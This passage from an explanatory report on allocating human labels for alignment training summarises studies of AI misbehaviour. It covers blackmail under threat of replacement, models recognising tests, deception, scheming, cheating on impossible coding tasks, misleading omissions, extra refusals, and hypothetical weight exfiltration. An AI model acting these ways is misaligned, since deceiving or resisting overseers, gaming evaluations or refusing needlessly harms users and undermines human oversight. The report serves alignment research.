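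A low score after this kind of training is hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies of the test and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from the training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the near-copies. The two models also differ in other ways, but training on near-copies of a test makes the test unreliable regardless.

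### Asking the assistant for advice

In the researchers' best dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Each user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In one example, a power grid's security architect asks how far to loosen a rule that requires human approval before automated defences can cut off part of the network. The assistant declines to name a number, asks what caused the accident that led to the rule, and suggests letting the system act alone only where the action is small and reversible.

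Three million tokens of this advice did as well on the test as 85 million tokens of near-copies. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many more kinds of misconduct than the test does.

The researchers generated the data in stages:

1. Claude reads a summary of the behaviour they are worried about, together with the constitution (Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave), and lists relevant principles.
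2. For each principle it proposes types of request, and for each type a scenario and a prompt.
3. It revises the prompts to remove recurring patterns, such as users who introduce themselves by name.
4. It answers each prompt with part of the constitution in view.
5. A fresh copy of Claude rewrites the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely.

The team could write a version of the shared folder case in this style. A user has a deadline, the folder is full, Sam is on holiday, and the user asks whether to delete Sam's old drafts. This is still a distinguishing situation, but a contractor can judge two pieces of advice by reading them, and nobody has to build a dummy account.

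### Was it the situation or the answer?

The researchers also removed individual steps from the process to see which ones mattered.

| Training situations | How the answers were produced | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Near-copies, 30M tokens | Ordinary answers that refuse the bait | 15% |
| Near-copies, 30M tokens | Added instructions | About 3% |
| Near-copies, 85M tokens | Added instructions | About 1% |
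| Advice, 3M tokens | Added instructions and final rewrite | About 1% |
| Advice, prompts not revised | Added instructions and final rewrite | 2% |
| Advice | Added instructions, no final rewrite | 19% |

Better answers made a large difference in both kinds of situation. Revising the prompts made almost no difference, since 2% is within the margin of error of 1%. Advice without the final rewrite barely helped. It did much worse than the near-copy sets whose answers also came from added instructions, though those sets were about ten times as large.

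The near-copies never went through the final rewrite, so the comparison between 3 million tokens of advice and 85 million tokens of near-copies mixes a change of situation with a change in the quality of the answers. Near-copies with rewritten answers might have done as well with just as few tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that advice, as a kind of situation, is 28 times as efficient. Answer quality might also explain the advice set's better result on the broad audit. The experiment does show that direct practice is unnecessary, because a model can learn to behave well when it has tools and is under pressure from conversations in which it has no tools and faces no pressure.

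A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the training situation. The researchers started with chat environments for reinforcement learning in which users made harmful requests or tried to trick the model. Most had a brief system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or none. In some of these environments, the researchers added descriptions of tools and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, including some that tried to make the harmful request seem acceptable. They did not change the users' messages, and the tools were never useful. Mixing in these environments made the model improve faster on the near-blackmail tests. The effect was small but significant, and it is unclear whether the tools or the system prompts caused it, because both changed together.

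Still, this is about the cheapest change the team could make. It can add file tools and varied instructions to the thousands of unlabelled prompts it uses for reinforcement learning without paying for more comparisons, as long as the reward model can score the answers sensibly.

### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), used a broader set of situations, combining 15 traits with 12 domains. The traits include truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong, and the domains include health, law, engineering and creative writing. For each combination, a language model wrote realistic conversations in which values conflict or facts are uncertain, along with criteria for a good answer. For truthfulness in health, a user asks about a clinical trial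 that the assistant cited earlier but nobody can find. For planning in engineering, a warehouse wants to update the firmware on 620 working robots to make their lights look brighter for an important visitor arriving in 50 minutes.

The researchers put these conversations into 5% of the data for reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one trained with the same amount of computing on ordinary data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements were statistically significant. The model did significantly worse on three tests, which the researchers don't name.

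Two further runs checked whether the gains came from overlap between the training domains and the tests. One left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on tests of health and mental health. In the other, a model trained only on health conversations beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and was significantly worse on one. The tests it improved on had little to do with medicine. For instance, its score for not cheating on a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

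To separate the effect of the situation from that of the reward, the researchers also trained a model on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant gain on any of ten tests, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. A team that collects well-chosen dilemmas but asks contractors which answer is more helpful may therefore gain nothing from them.

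Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on a set of alignment tests, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. When the researchers looked only at questions that neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. But it scored almost the same as the baseline on a test for scheming (0.551 against 0.549) and on two tests for deception, so refusals may account for most of the gain on those tests. It kept a large advantage in avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks.

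The study doesn't show how many domains a developer needs. The health-only model gained an average of 11.3 points and the twelve-domain model 9.1, but they were measured on different sets of tests. If anything, the health-only model's strong result is a reason to doubt that the breadth of the grid accounted for most of the twelve-domain model's gain.

### Predicting which values travel together

The team can't run an experiment like this for every pair of strata, so it would help to know beforehand which labels are likely to carry over. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between values on a large scale and then tried to predict it.

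They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. For 49 of these they could find enough data to train models with DPO on 4,000 comparisons per value, and they also fine-tuned models on written examples of each value. They did this with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. To see how training on one value changed the others, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is the share of conflicts in which the base model acts on a given value, and a′ the share after training on another one, the transfer is

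(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

Suppose the base model respects ownership in 60% of conflicts, and training it to respect spending limits raises this to 70%. Training closed a quarter of the gap to 100%, so the transfer is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25.

The researchers then compared several ways of predicting these numbers before any training. The simplest was to measure how similar the written descriptions of two values are, but this was nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.05 with the actual transfer. Comparing examples of behaviour that follows or violates each value worked considerably better. The best method averaged the model's internal activations over answers that support a value, subtracted the average over answers that oppose it, and compared the resulting directions for two values. Its correlation was 0.45, and the highest possible for a measure of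 this kind was about 0.89.

If the team draws its strata by the names of the values at stake, it may group values where training on one doesn't improve behaviour on the other, and separate values where it does. "Respects ownership" and "stays within a spending limit" sound different, but a model may treat both as questions of permission. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues also sorted 266 values from real conversations into four groups by their activations. On a measure of how well a grouping captures actual transfer, these groups scored 2.61, compared with 0.95 for a taxonomy based on descriptions and 1.62 for one based on theories of human values.

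To apply this, the team could have an open model write a few good and bad answers for each candidate stratum and compute the directions. One open model would be enough, because similarities between values were much the same in different base models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Strata with similar directions could share a budget, while a stratum unlike all the others would need its own labels. This method is only good for a first look, because a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of transfers, and because the study compared values, while several of the team's strata are topics.

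### The same labels after different training

Transfer also depends on what a model learned before fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which were trained on different documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. One set of documents attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same statements, such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie".

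The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions. The documents determined which value each model learned, because the cheese data fit both values equally well, just as the team's recipe comparisons fit a reward with or without a penalty for broken rules.

The same method worked on agents in danger of being replaced. The documents explained why a model should accept being replaced, and the fine-tuning used only short conversations. Together they lowered the misconduct rate from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another, and neither lowered it nearly as much alone. Without the documents, fine-tuning that also taught the model to reason through the rules lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for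 a similar result. That doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents, and on the second model the advantage faded when there was plenty of fine-tuning data with reasoning.

How the documents were written mattered too. One of the models bent its own safety rules to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases when the documents contained only bare rules, 12% when the rules were more detailed, and 2% when the documents also explained the values behind the rules.

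A transfer figure measured on one model may not hold for another. It would make sense for the team to write a few pages on why the assistant should respect other people's files, train the model on documents based on those pages, and only then measure how much its labels help.

### Rare decisions with high stakes

These results all concern failures that people had already seen. In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), Seth Herd argues for also training models on decisions that have hardly come up yet but would matter enormously. He compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three, four and five tines may well fail on one with two or six, and an assistant trained on small tasks would have to generalise much further to handle great power responsibly.

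He proposes scenarios like these:

- A user argues convincingly that the model should smuggle its own weights out of the developer's control to prevent a disaster.
- A strong argument leads to the conclusion that the model's real goal differs from the one it was given.
- The model realises that it could influence the people around it so that the world runs in ways nearly everyone would prefer.

Herd would vary the details, length and setting of each scenario widely and give the scenarios a small share of training, since most training has to prepare the model for ordinary use. The reasoning is the same as for the team's harm weights, because allocating labels by frequency would leave none for decisions that almost never come up.

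He also notes that the idea could fail if the rest of training rewards a model for seeking power. A few scenarios that teach the model to call itself a helpful assistant would then give it a false account of its goals, and a strong reasoner may notice. He offers no experiment of his own and says that little work so far bears directly on the question.

### Do such scenarios teach models to spot tests?

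A more immediate worry is that such scenarios look staged. A model trained on many of them might learn to behave well only when a situation looks like a test, since that rule fits the training data as well as the intended one.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Anthropic searched the later stages of training for remarks about being evaluated and found them largely in environments about higher-stakes agentic alignment. One remark was "This is a test of whether I will: Falsify financial documents". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 16.6% of the Institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. In tests by the non-profit Apollo Research, the figure was 58%, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions in only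 two of about 52,000 runs of Anthropic's own scenarios. Apollo could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to recognising the tests.

Training on near-copies of the blackmail test can't fully explain why models speculate about being tested. According to Kutasov and colleagues, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 had trained on them. Haiku 4.5 was the most prone to speculate, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so about as often as Sonnet 4.5. The Opus 4.5 system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, attributes the drop relative to Haiku to removing parts of training that had accidentally encouraged such reasoning, without saying which parts. It adds that the speculation came up mostly in unusual or unrealistic environments and, judging by the model's internals, was not hiding bad behaviour to a significant degree.

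The problem has persisted. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 also did so more than its recent predecessors, although one automated audit suggested the opposite.

On balance, the objection applies more to scenarios that look artificial than to including high-stakes decisions at all. OpenAI's trait-trained model improved on 14 of the 16 tests that used data from real use, so those gains don't depend on prompts that look like a benchmark. Herd's three scenarios would need a lot of changes to look real, as would a dummy folder with four files, one of them called "Sam_IMPORTANT_do_not_delete". The team would do better to copy the clutter of real folders and let the assistant find out who owns the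 file from its history.

### When indirect labels are the better buy

A label in one kind of situation can be worth buying for its effect on another. Suppose the team wants to improve the assistant's behaviour in pressured tasks. Let T be the number of direct labels that one indirect label replaces, so that T = 0.5 means two comparisons of advice teach the assistant as much about pressured tasks as one comparison of pressured tasks. For the price of one direct label, the team can buy (direct price / indirect price) indirect ones, each worth T. The indirect label is therefore the better buy if

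T > (price of an indirect label) / (price of a direct label)

If a contractor needs 20 minutes to inspect what the assistant did in a dummy account and 5 minutes to compare two pieces of advice, comparing advice is the better use of their time when T exceeds 0.25.

Most labels affect more than one stratum. Let v_k be the amount by which one more direct label in stratum k would lower the weighted loss, which the team can estimate from the learning curve for that stratum. A label in situation s, at price c_s, then buys

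(1/c_s) × the sum over k of T_sk × v_k

where T_sk is the number of direct labels in stratum k that it replaces.

Suppose an ordinary comparison costs 1 unit and a pressured task costs 4. If the team has split its budget well, spending one more unit lowers the loss by the same amount in every stratum. If we call this amount 1, a pressured label is worth 4 and any other label is worth 1. Now suppose a comparison of advice costs 1 unit and has a T of 0.2 for pressured tasks, which is below the threshold, and 0.15 each for medical questions and for money and law. Its total value is 0.2 × 4 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.1, which is more than any direct label provides per unit spent. If pressured tasks were the only target, its value would be only 0.8, and direct labels would be the better choice.

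T can also be negative. If the same advice made the assistant so cautious that each label cancelled 0.15 of the value of an everyday label, the total would drop to 0.95 and the team should buy direct labels. The extra refusals in OpenAI's study are an example of this kind of harm. Anthropic describes a stranger example, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web, received fake news that Anthropic had closed a research team in a scandal, and gave the user a cheerful summary that omitted the story. This probably happened because the model had been trained to ignore suspicious text in search results, and that sensible lesson carried over into misleading the user.

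To estimate T, the team should compare how many labels of each kind it takes to reach the same result. Comparing the gains from equal numbers of labels would be misleading, because each additional label adds less. Kutasov and colleagues' figures would give a T of about 28 per token for advice, but the final rewrite inflates that estimate. The team could start with a smaller test, collecting 50 comparisons on pressured tasks and, for the same money, 200 comparisons of advice. It could then see which batch improves its reward model more on pressured tasks held out of training. With so few comparisons to check against, it would notice only a large difference.

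T will also fall as the team buys more. An assistant can learn from advice that Sam's files are Sam's to delete, but it needs practice with folders to learn to look up the owner before emptying one.

### Data that models wrote and graded

People produced hardly any of this training data. Claude wrote the dilemmas, answered them and rewrote the answers. A language model wrote OpenAI's conversations and their grading criteria. Li and colleagues also used synthetic documents. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues drew partly on existing preference data, but used a language model to judge the trained models' behaviour. These studies are better evidence about which situations to train on than about how to use people's time, because none of them had to weigh how long each example would take a contractor.

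Collecting this much data is feasible. The one advice conversation that Kutasov and colleagues publish in full is roughly 900 words long, and at that length 3 million tokens would be about 2,000 to 3,000 conversations, close to the team's 2,000 comparisons. But if a person spent an hour on each answer, writing them all would take more than a year of full-time work. Since the quality of the answers mattered so much, it may be better for people to write the principles, let a model draft answers from them, and correct the drafts.

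If the team collects comparisons instead, at least one of the two answers to a pressured task or dilemma should give its reasons. Otherwise raters can't favour the reasoning that made good behaviour carry over in Anthropic's experiments.

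## Running the collection in rounds and checking the result

The team can now combine these steps into one procedure:

1. Write down the target distribution and the harm weights.
2. Build the pool, record where each candidate came from, group near-copies together, and assign every candidate to a stratum.
3. Choose the 300 checking situations and keep them out of training.
4. Spend 600 labels on a first round that covers every stratum.
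5. Fit learning curves and work out a new split.
6. Spend a few hundred more labels, look for signs of trouble, and return to step 5 until the other 1,400 labels run out or a stopping rule applies.
7. Train the final reward model and assistant, then collect the 300 checking labels.

### The checking set

The team has to choose the checking situations before selecting any for training, because a selection method would otherwise take the most unusual situations for training and leave an easier set for the test. It draws 75 at random from each stratum, using only log entries. Most of the pool's 800 pressured tasks are invented, so a test drawn from the whole pool would give little information about real ones. The team also has to remove near-copies of the checking situations from the training pool.

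Equal numbers per stratum don't match real use, so the team weights the results:

overall accuracy = the sum over strata of (share of use) × (accuracy in that stratum)

Suppose the final reward model agrees with contractors on 74% of everyday comparisons, 72% of medical ones, 72% of financial and legal ones, and 40% of pressured ones. The simple average is 64.5%, but the average weighted by use is 73.3%, with a standard error of about 4.1 points. A random sample of 300 would give a more precise overall figure, but it would contain too few pressured tasks to detect the low agreement on them. If the team weights the strata by harm instead, the average is 65.6%, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

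Collecting these labels last lets contractors compare two answers from the finished assistant and flag any broken rules. It also stops the team from tuning its choices to the checking set. If the team used that set to choose among five equally good reward models, the chosen model's harm-weighted accuracy would look up to about 3 points higher than it is.

### The first 600 labels

In the first round, each stratum gets 150 labels. Software divides the stratum into 150 clusters, and the team draws one situation at random from each cluster. This spreads the labels across the stratum, and every situation still has a known chance of selection (one divided by the size of its cluster).

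To estimate the error in each stratum, the team trains a reward model on four-fifths of the labels, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every label has been used for testing. It weights each result by cluster size. Suppose the model disagrees with contractors on 30% of comparisons in three of the strata and 44% in the fourth, pressured tasks. Contractors agree with each other 73% of the time, which implies that about 16% of single labels are wrong, and even a perfect model would disagree with those. The avoidable error is therefore 14 points in three strata and 28 in the fourth. This 14-point difference has a standard error of at least 5.5 points, so it is probably real.

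The slope of each curve is harder to estimate. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) describes a method that fits a power law plus a constant and weights each point twice as heavily as the one before, so that the curve fits best at large sizes. With 150 labels per stratum, the team has too few points to use this method and would do better to keep α at 0.5 and change only the heights.

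Doubling the height for pressured tasks in the budget formula raises their planned total from 467 labels to 651. The planned totals fall from 638 to 561 for everyday requests, from 527 to 464 for medical questions, and from 368 to 324 for money and law. The team has already collected 150 labels in each stratum. If the second round has 500 labels, the team divides them in proportion to what remains of each total, with 147 for everyday requests, 112 for medical questions, 62 for money and law, and 179 for pressured tasks. Only 725 pressured tasks remain after the team sets aside the checking set, so contractors may need to write new ones to replace near-copies.

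### Placing the other 1,400

The team could spend the rest in rounds of 500, 500 and 400. In each stratum, it might choose two-thirds of the situations with a selection method and the other third at random. The random third is useful for updating the learning curves. As *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) points out, active selection produces a different type of curve, because the examples are no longer independent draws from one distribution.

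After each round, several signs should make the team change course.

| Sign | How the team can notice it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Queries bunch in one region | Most of a stratum's new situations come from a few clusters | Limit the number per cluster |
| Contractors agree less | Second opinions on about 50 comparisons | Read the disputed cases, then fix the instructions or drop near-ties |
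| Only labelled kinds of situation improve | Tests on kinds left out of training | Collect more kinds, with fewer labels in each |
| Selected labels teach no more than random ones | Two reward models trained on equal numbers of each | Return to random choice within strata |
| A stratum stops improving | No clear gain in two rounds | Check its labels and answers, then move its budget elsewhere |

Small samples make some of these signs unreliable. If agreement fell from 73% to 55% with 50 comparisons per round, the drop would be only about twice its standard error. A drop like that justifies reading the comparisons but not abandoning the method.

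The comparison with random choice should count the full cost. Suppose 450 selected labels work as well as 500 random ones, and each label costs $5. Selection saves $250 on labels, but it loses money overall if the extra computing and staff time cost more than that.

### Why training labels can't measure performance

Suppose an assistant fails on 5% of 900 easy requests and 50% of 100 hard ones, which is 9.5% overall. A method that takes half its queries from the hard requests would find failures in 27.5% of them. If the team knows the probability q of choosing each situation, it can correct for this:

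estimated loss = (1/M) × the sum over labelled situations of loss / (N × q)

M is the number of labels and N is the size of the pool. In the example, each easy request gets a weight of 1.8 and each hard one 0.2, which brings the expected estimate back to 9.5%. The weights remove the bias, but the variance is only about 5% lower than with ordinary random sampling, because each failure on an easy request is weighted so heavily.

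This formula allows the same situation to come up twice. For selection without repeats, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, give the m-th label the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1)

where q_m is the probability of choosing that situation at step m.

These weights don't work for a method that always takes the highest-scoring situation, because every other situation then has a selection probability of zero. Farthest-first selection has this problem once it has a starting point. Even where the weights work, they recover only the average for the pool, which may differ from the average in real use.

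Training on the labels causes another problem, which *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) calls overfitting bias. A model fits the examples it has trained on, so its results on those examples look too good, however carefully the team weights them. The simplest way to avoid both problems is to keep a separate random sample, as the team has done.

The same correction isn't always worth making during training. According to *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), the bias from active selection hurts simple models such as linear regression but can help neural networks generalise.

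### Getting more from a small test

Kossen and colleagues use the weights to choose *test* examples actively. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts the tested model's loss on each example, and the method picks examples with probability proportional to that prediction. On image-recognition tasks, the method needed about a quarter to a half as many labels as random testing to reach the same precision. The surrogate has to differ from the tested model because the tested model may assign high confidence to its worst mistakes. Choosing examples by one network's own uncertainty gave worse results than random testing.

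Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% on text classification. The main failure came from a dataset with many wrong labels, which is a warning for anyone using noisy human judgements. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two importance-weighted methods failed to beat random testing on tasks where a language model has to write its answer. The weights can cause problems on these tasks because an example that the surrogate wrongly rates as easy is rarely picked, but gets a huge weight when it is. Stratified sampling, with more labels where the surrogate's answers were inconsistent, saved an average of 22.9% of the labels. The team's stratified check is therefore a sensible default.

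*Prediction-powered inference*, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adds cheap predictions to a few human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies it to evaluation with this formula:

estimate = λ × (average prediction on unlabelled examples) + average of (human result − λ × prediction) on labelled examples

Suppose an AI judge finds that the reward model picks the better answer in 80% of 5,000 unlabelled everyday comparisons. On the 75 comparisons that contractors labelled, the figure is 78% by the judge's labels and 72% by the contractors'. With λ at 1, the estimate is 80% + 72% − 78% = 74%.

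If the judge and the contractors agree on 85% of the labelled comparisons, the standard error falls from 5.2 points to 4.5, but if they agree on only 70%, it rises to 6.3. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing λ from the data, so that a poor judge gets little weight. A biased judge doesn't bias the result, because the human labels correct the judge's bias on average.

### No failures in 75 tests

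Suppose the finished assistant attempts each of the 75 pressured checking tasks once, and contractors find no broken rules. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^75. That chance falls to 5% when p is 3.9%, so at 95% confidence the assistant could still break a rule in up to about 4% of pressured tasks. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

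A million requests to the assistant now include about 10,000 pressured tasks. A failure rate of 3.9% would mean about 390 broken rules. If pressured tasks grew to 20% of requests, the same rate would mean about 7,800.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly the trial's researchers looked for them. If contractors notice only 80% of broken rules, the team's limit rises from 3.9% to 4.9%. The tests also have to be independent. If the 75 tasks came from 15 templates, and the assistant always handled tasks from the same template in the same way, the team would have only 15 independent tests and a limit of 18%.

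### Holding out whole kinds of situation

The 4% limit applies only to tasks like those in the sample. In *Generalization Analogies* (2023), Clymer, Baker and colleagues built a testbed for the harder question of how models behave on other kinds of tasks. They trained reward models to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better, then tested them across 69 changes of situation.

Some large differences between the training and test situations reduced accuracy only a little. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on Python instructions was 84% accurate on questions about US history. But models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred a disobedient response when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. In ordinary instructions, a good response is both obedient and typical of what a helpful person might write, so the training data didn't separate the two. Larger models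 did better when the subject obviously changed, but on average they did no better on tests designed to expose this kind of confusion.

The researchers collected 15 difficult changes in a benchmark called GENIES. They measured generalisation as

(S − Z) / T

where S is accuracy in the new situation after training in the old one, Z is the accuracy of simply picking the response that the language model finds more predictable, and T is the accuracy after training in the new situation itself. The highest achievable average was about 48%. Standard fine-tuning scored 94% on held-out examples from familiar situations but only 4% on this measure. The best method scored 86% on the familiar examples and 12% on the measure, though it was near or below chance on six of the 15 changes. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the method that generalised less well. The researchers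 selected these changes because models handled them badly, so the figures don't describe a typical change.

Accuracy also drops sharply when newer reward models are tested on a different dataset. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of judgements about helpfulness. It was 79.3% accurate on held-out examples from that dataset but 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. A model trained on Anthropic's comparisons reached 72.6% on them, so about 12 points of the 18-point drop reflect poor transfer and the rest reflects a harder test.

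The transfer gap averaged 5.2 points across all the pairs of datasets tested, but it was negative in some pairs. For example, a model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data did better on another safety dataset than a model trained on that other dataset. The datasets differed in prompts, answers and labelling rules, so these results don't isolate the effect of the situation.

Even a change of format can lower a reward model's accuracy. In RewardBench, a common test for reward models, every correct maths solution presented its final answer in one format and every wrong solution in another. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the formats in *reWordBench*, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. More held-out examples with the same quirk would never have revealed this. Reward models can also fail to follow different users' preferences. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which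 tests this ability, the best of 24 models picked the right response only 49% of the time.

The team can test whether its reward model has learned a general respect for permission without buying more labels. Suppose its pressured tasks cover ten kinds of rule, such as file ownership, spending limits and private data. The team trains ten reward models, leaving a different kind out of each one's training data, and tests each model on the kind it missed. If accuracy is 74% on familiar kinds and 55% on missing ones, the model has probably learned separate rules instead, and the next round should add new kinds. Even if all ten models passed and the ten kinds were a random sample of all the rules that matter, the model could still fail on up to 26% of kinds, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample includes only kinds that somebody thought of.

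The finished assistant needs a similar test, and it would be worth using 50 labels from the last round for it. People who haven't seen the training tasks could write test tasks about rules that appear in none of the training tasks. If the team later trains on these test tasks, it will need new ones, since training on near-copies of Anthropic's blackmail test made that test unreliable.

A second reward model trained on different data can expose other mistakes. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the reward model used in training favoured refusing to answer a harmless question about the health benefits of yogurt, while a held-out model penalised the refusal.

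### When to stop

Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, express the decision to stop as a total cost:

(1 − accuracy) × (cost of a mistake) × (number of future decisions) + (number of labels) × (price of a label)

The team should keep buying labels as long as the next label is expected to prevent mistakes that would cost more than the label itself. On the fitted curve, the 651st pressured label lowers the reward model's error by about 0.0001. If the assistant's error rate falls by the same amount, that label would prevent about ten mistakes over 100,000 future pressured tasks. At $10 per label, it is worth buying if a mistake costs more than about $1. When mistakes can delete files, the team will probably run out of money before reaching the point where it should stop.

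Learning curves are an unreliable basis for precise targets. To halve an error measured at 150 labels, the team needs 600 labels if α is 0.5 but about 1,500 if α is 0.3. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) warns that small mistakes in extrapolating accuracy can cause large mistakes in the estimated number of labels. The team should therefore recalculate the target after each round and stop collecting labels for a stratum only after two rounds without a clear gain.

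Other stopping rules need no test labels. One stops collection when successive models make almost the same predictions on a fixed set of examples, and several stop it when the model is confident enough. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compared 13 rules and found that none was best for every application. For pressured tasks, both kinds of rule are dangerous on their own, because a reward model that has learned only helpfulness can make stable, confident predictions that are wrong.

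The team should also decide before it starts how many times it will run the final test. If the assistant breaks a rule in 4% of pressured tasks, a set of 75 tasks has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. If the team made only trivial changes and tried up to ten fresh sets until one showed no failures, it would have about a 38% chance of getting such a set, even though the assistant was no safer than before.
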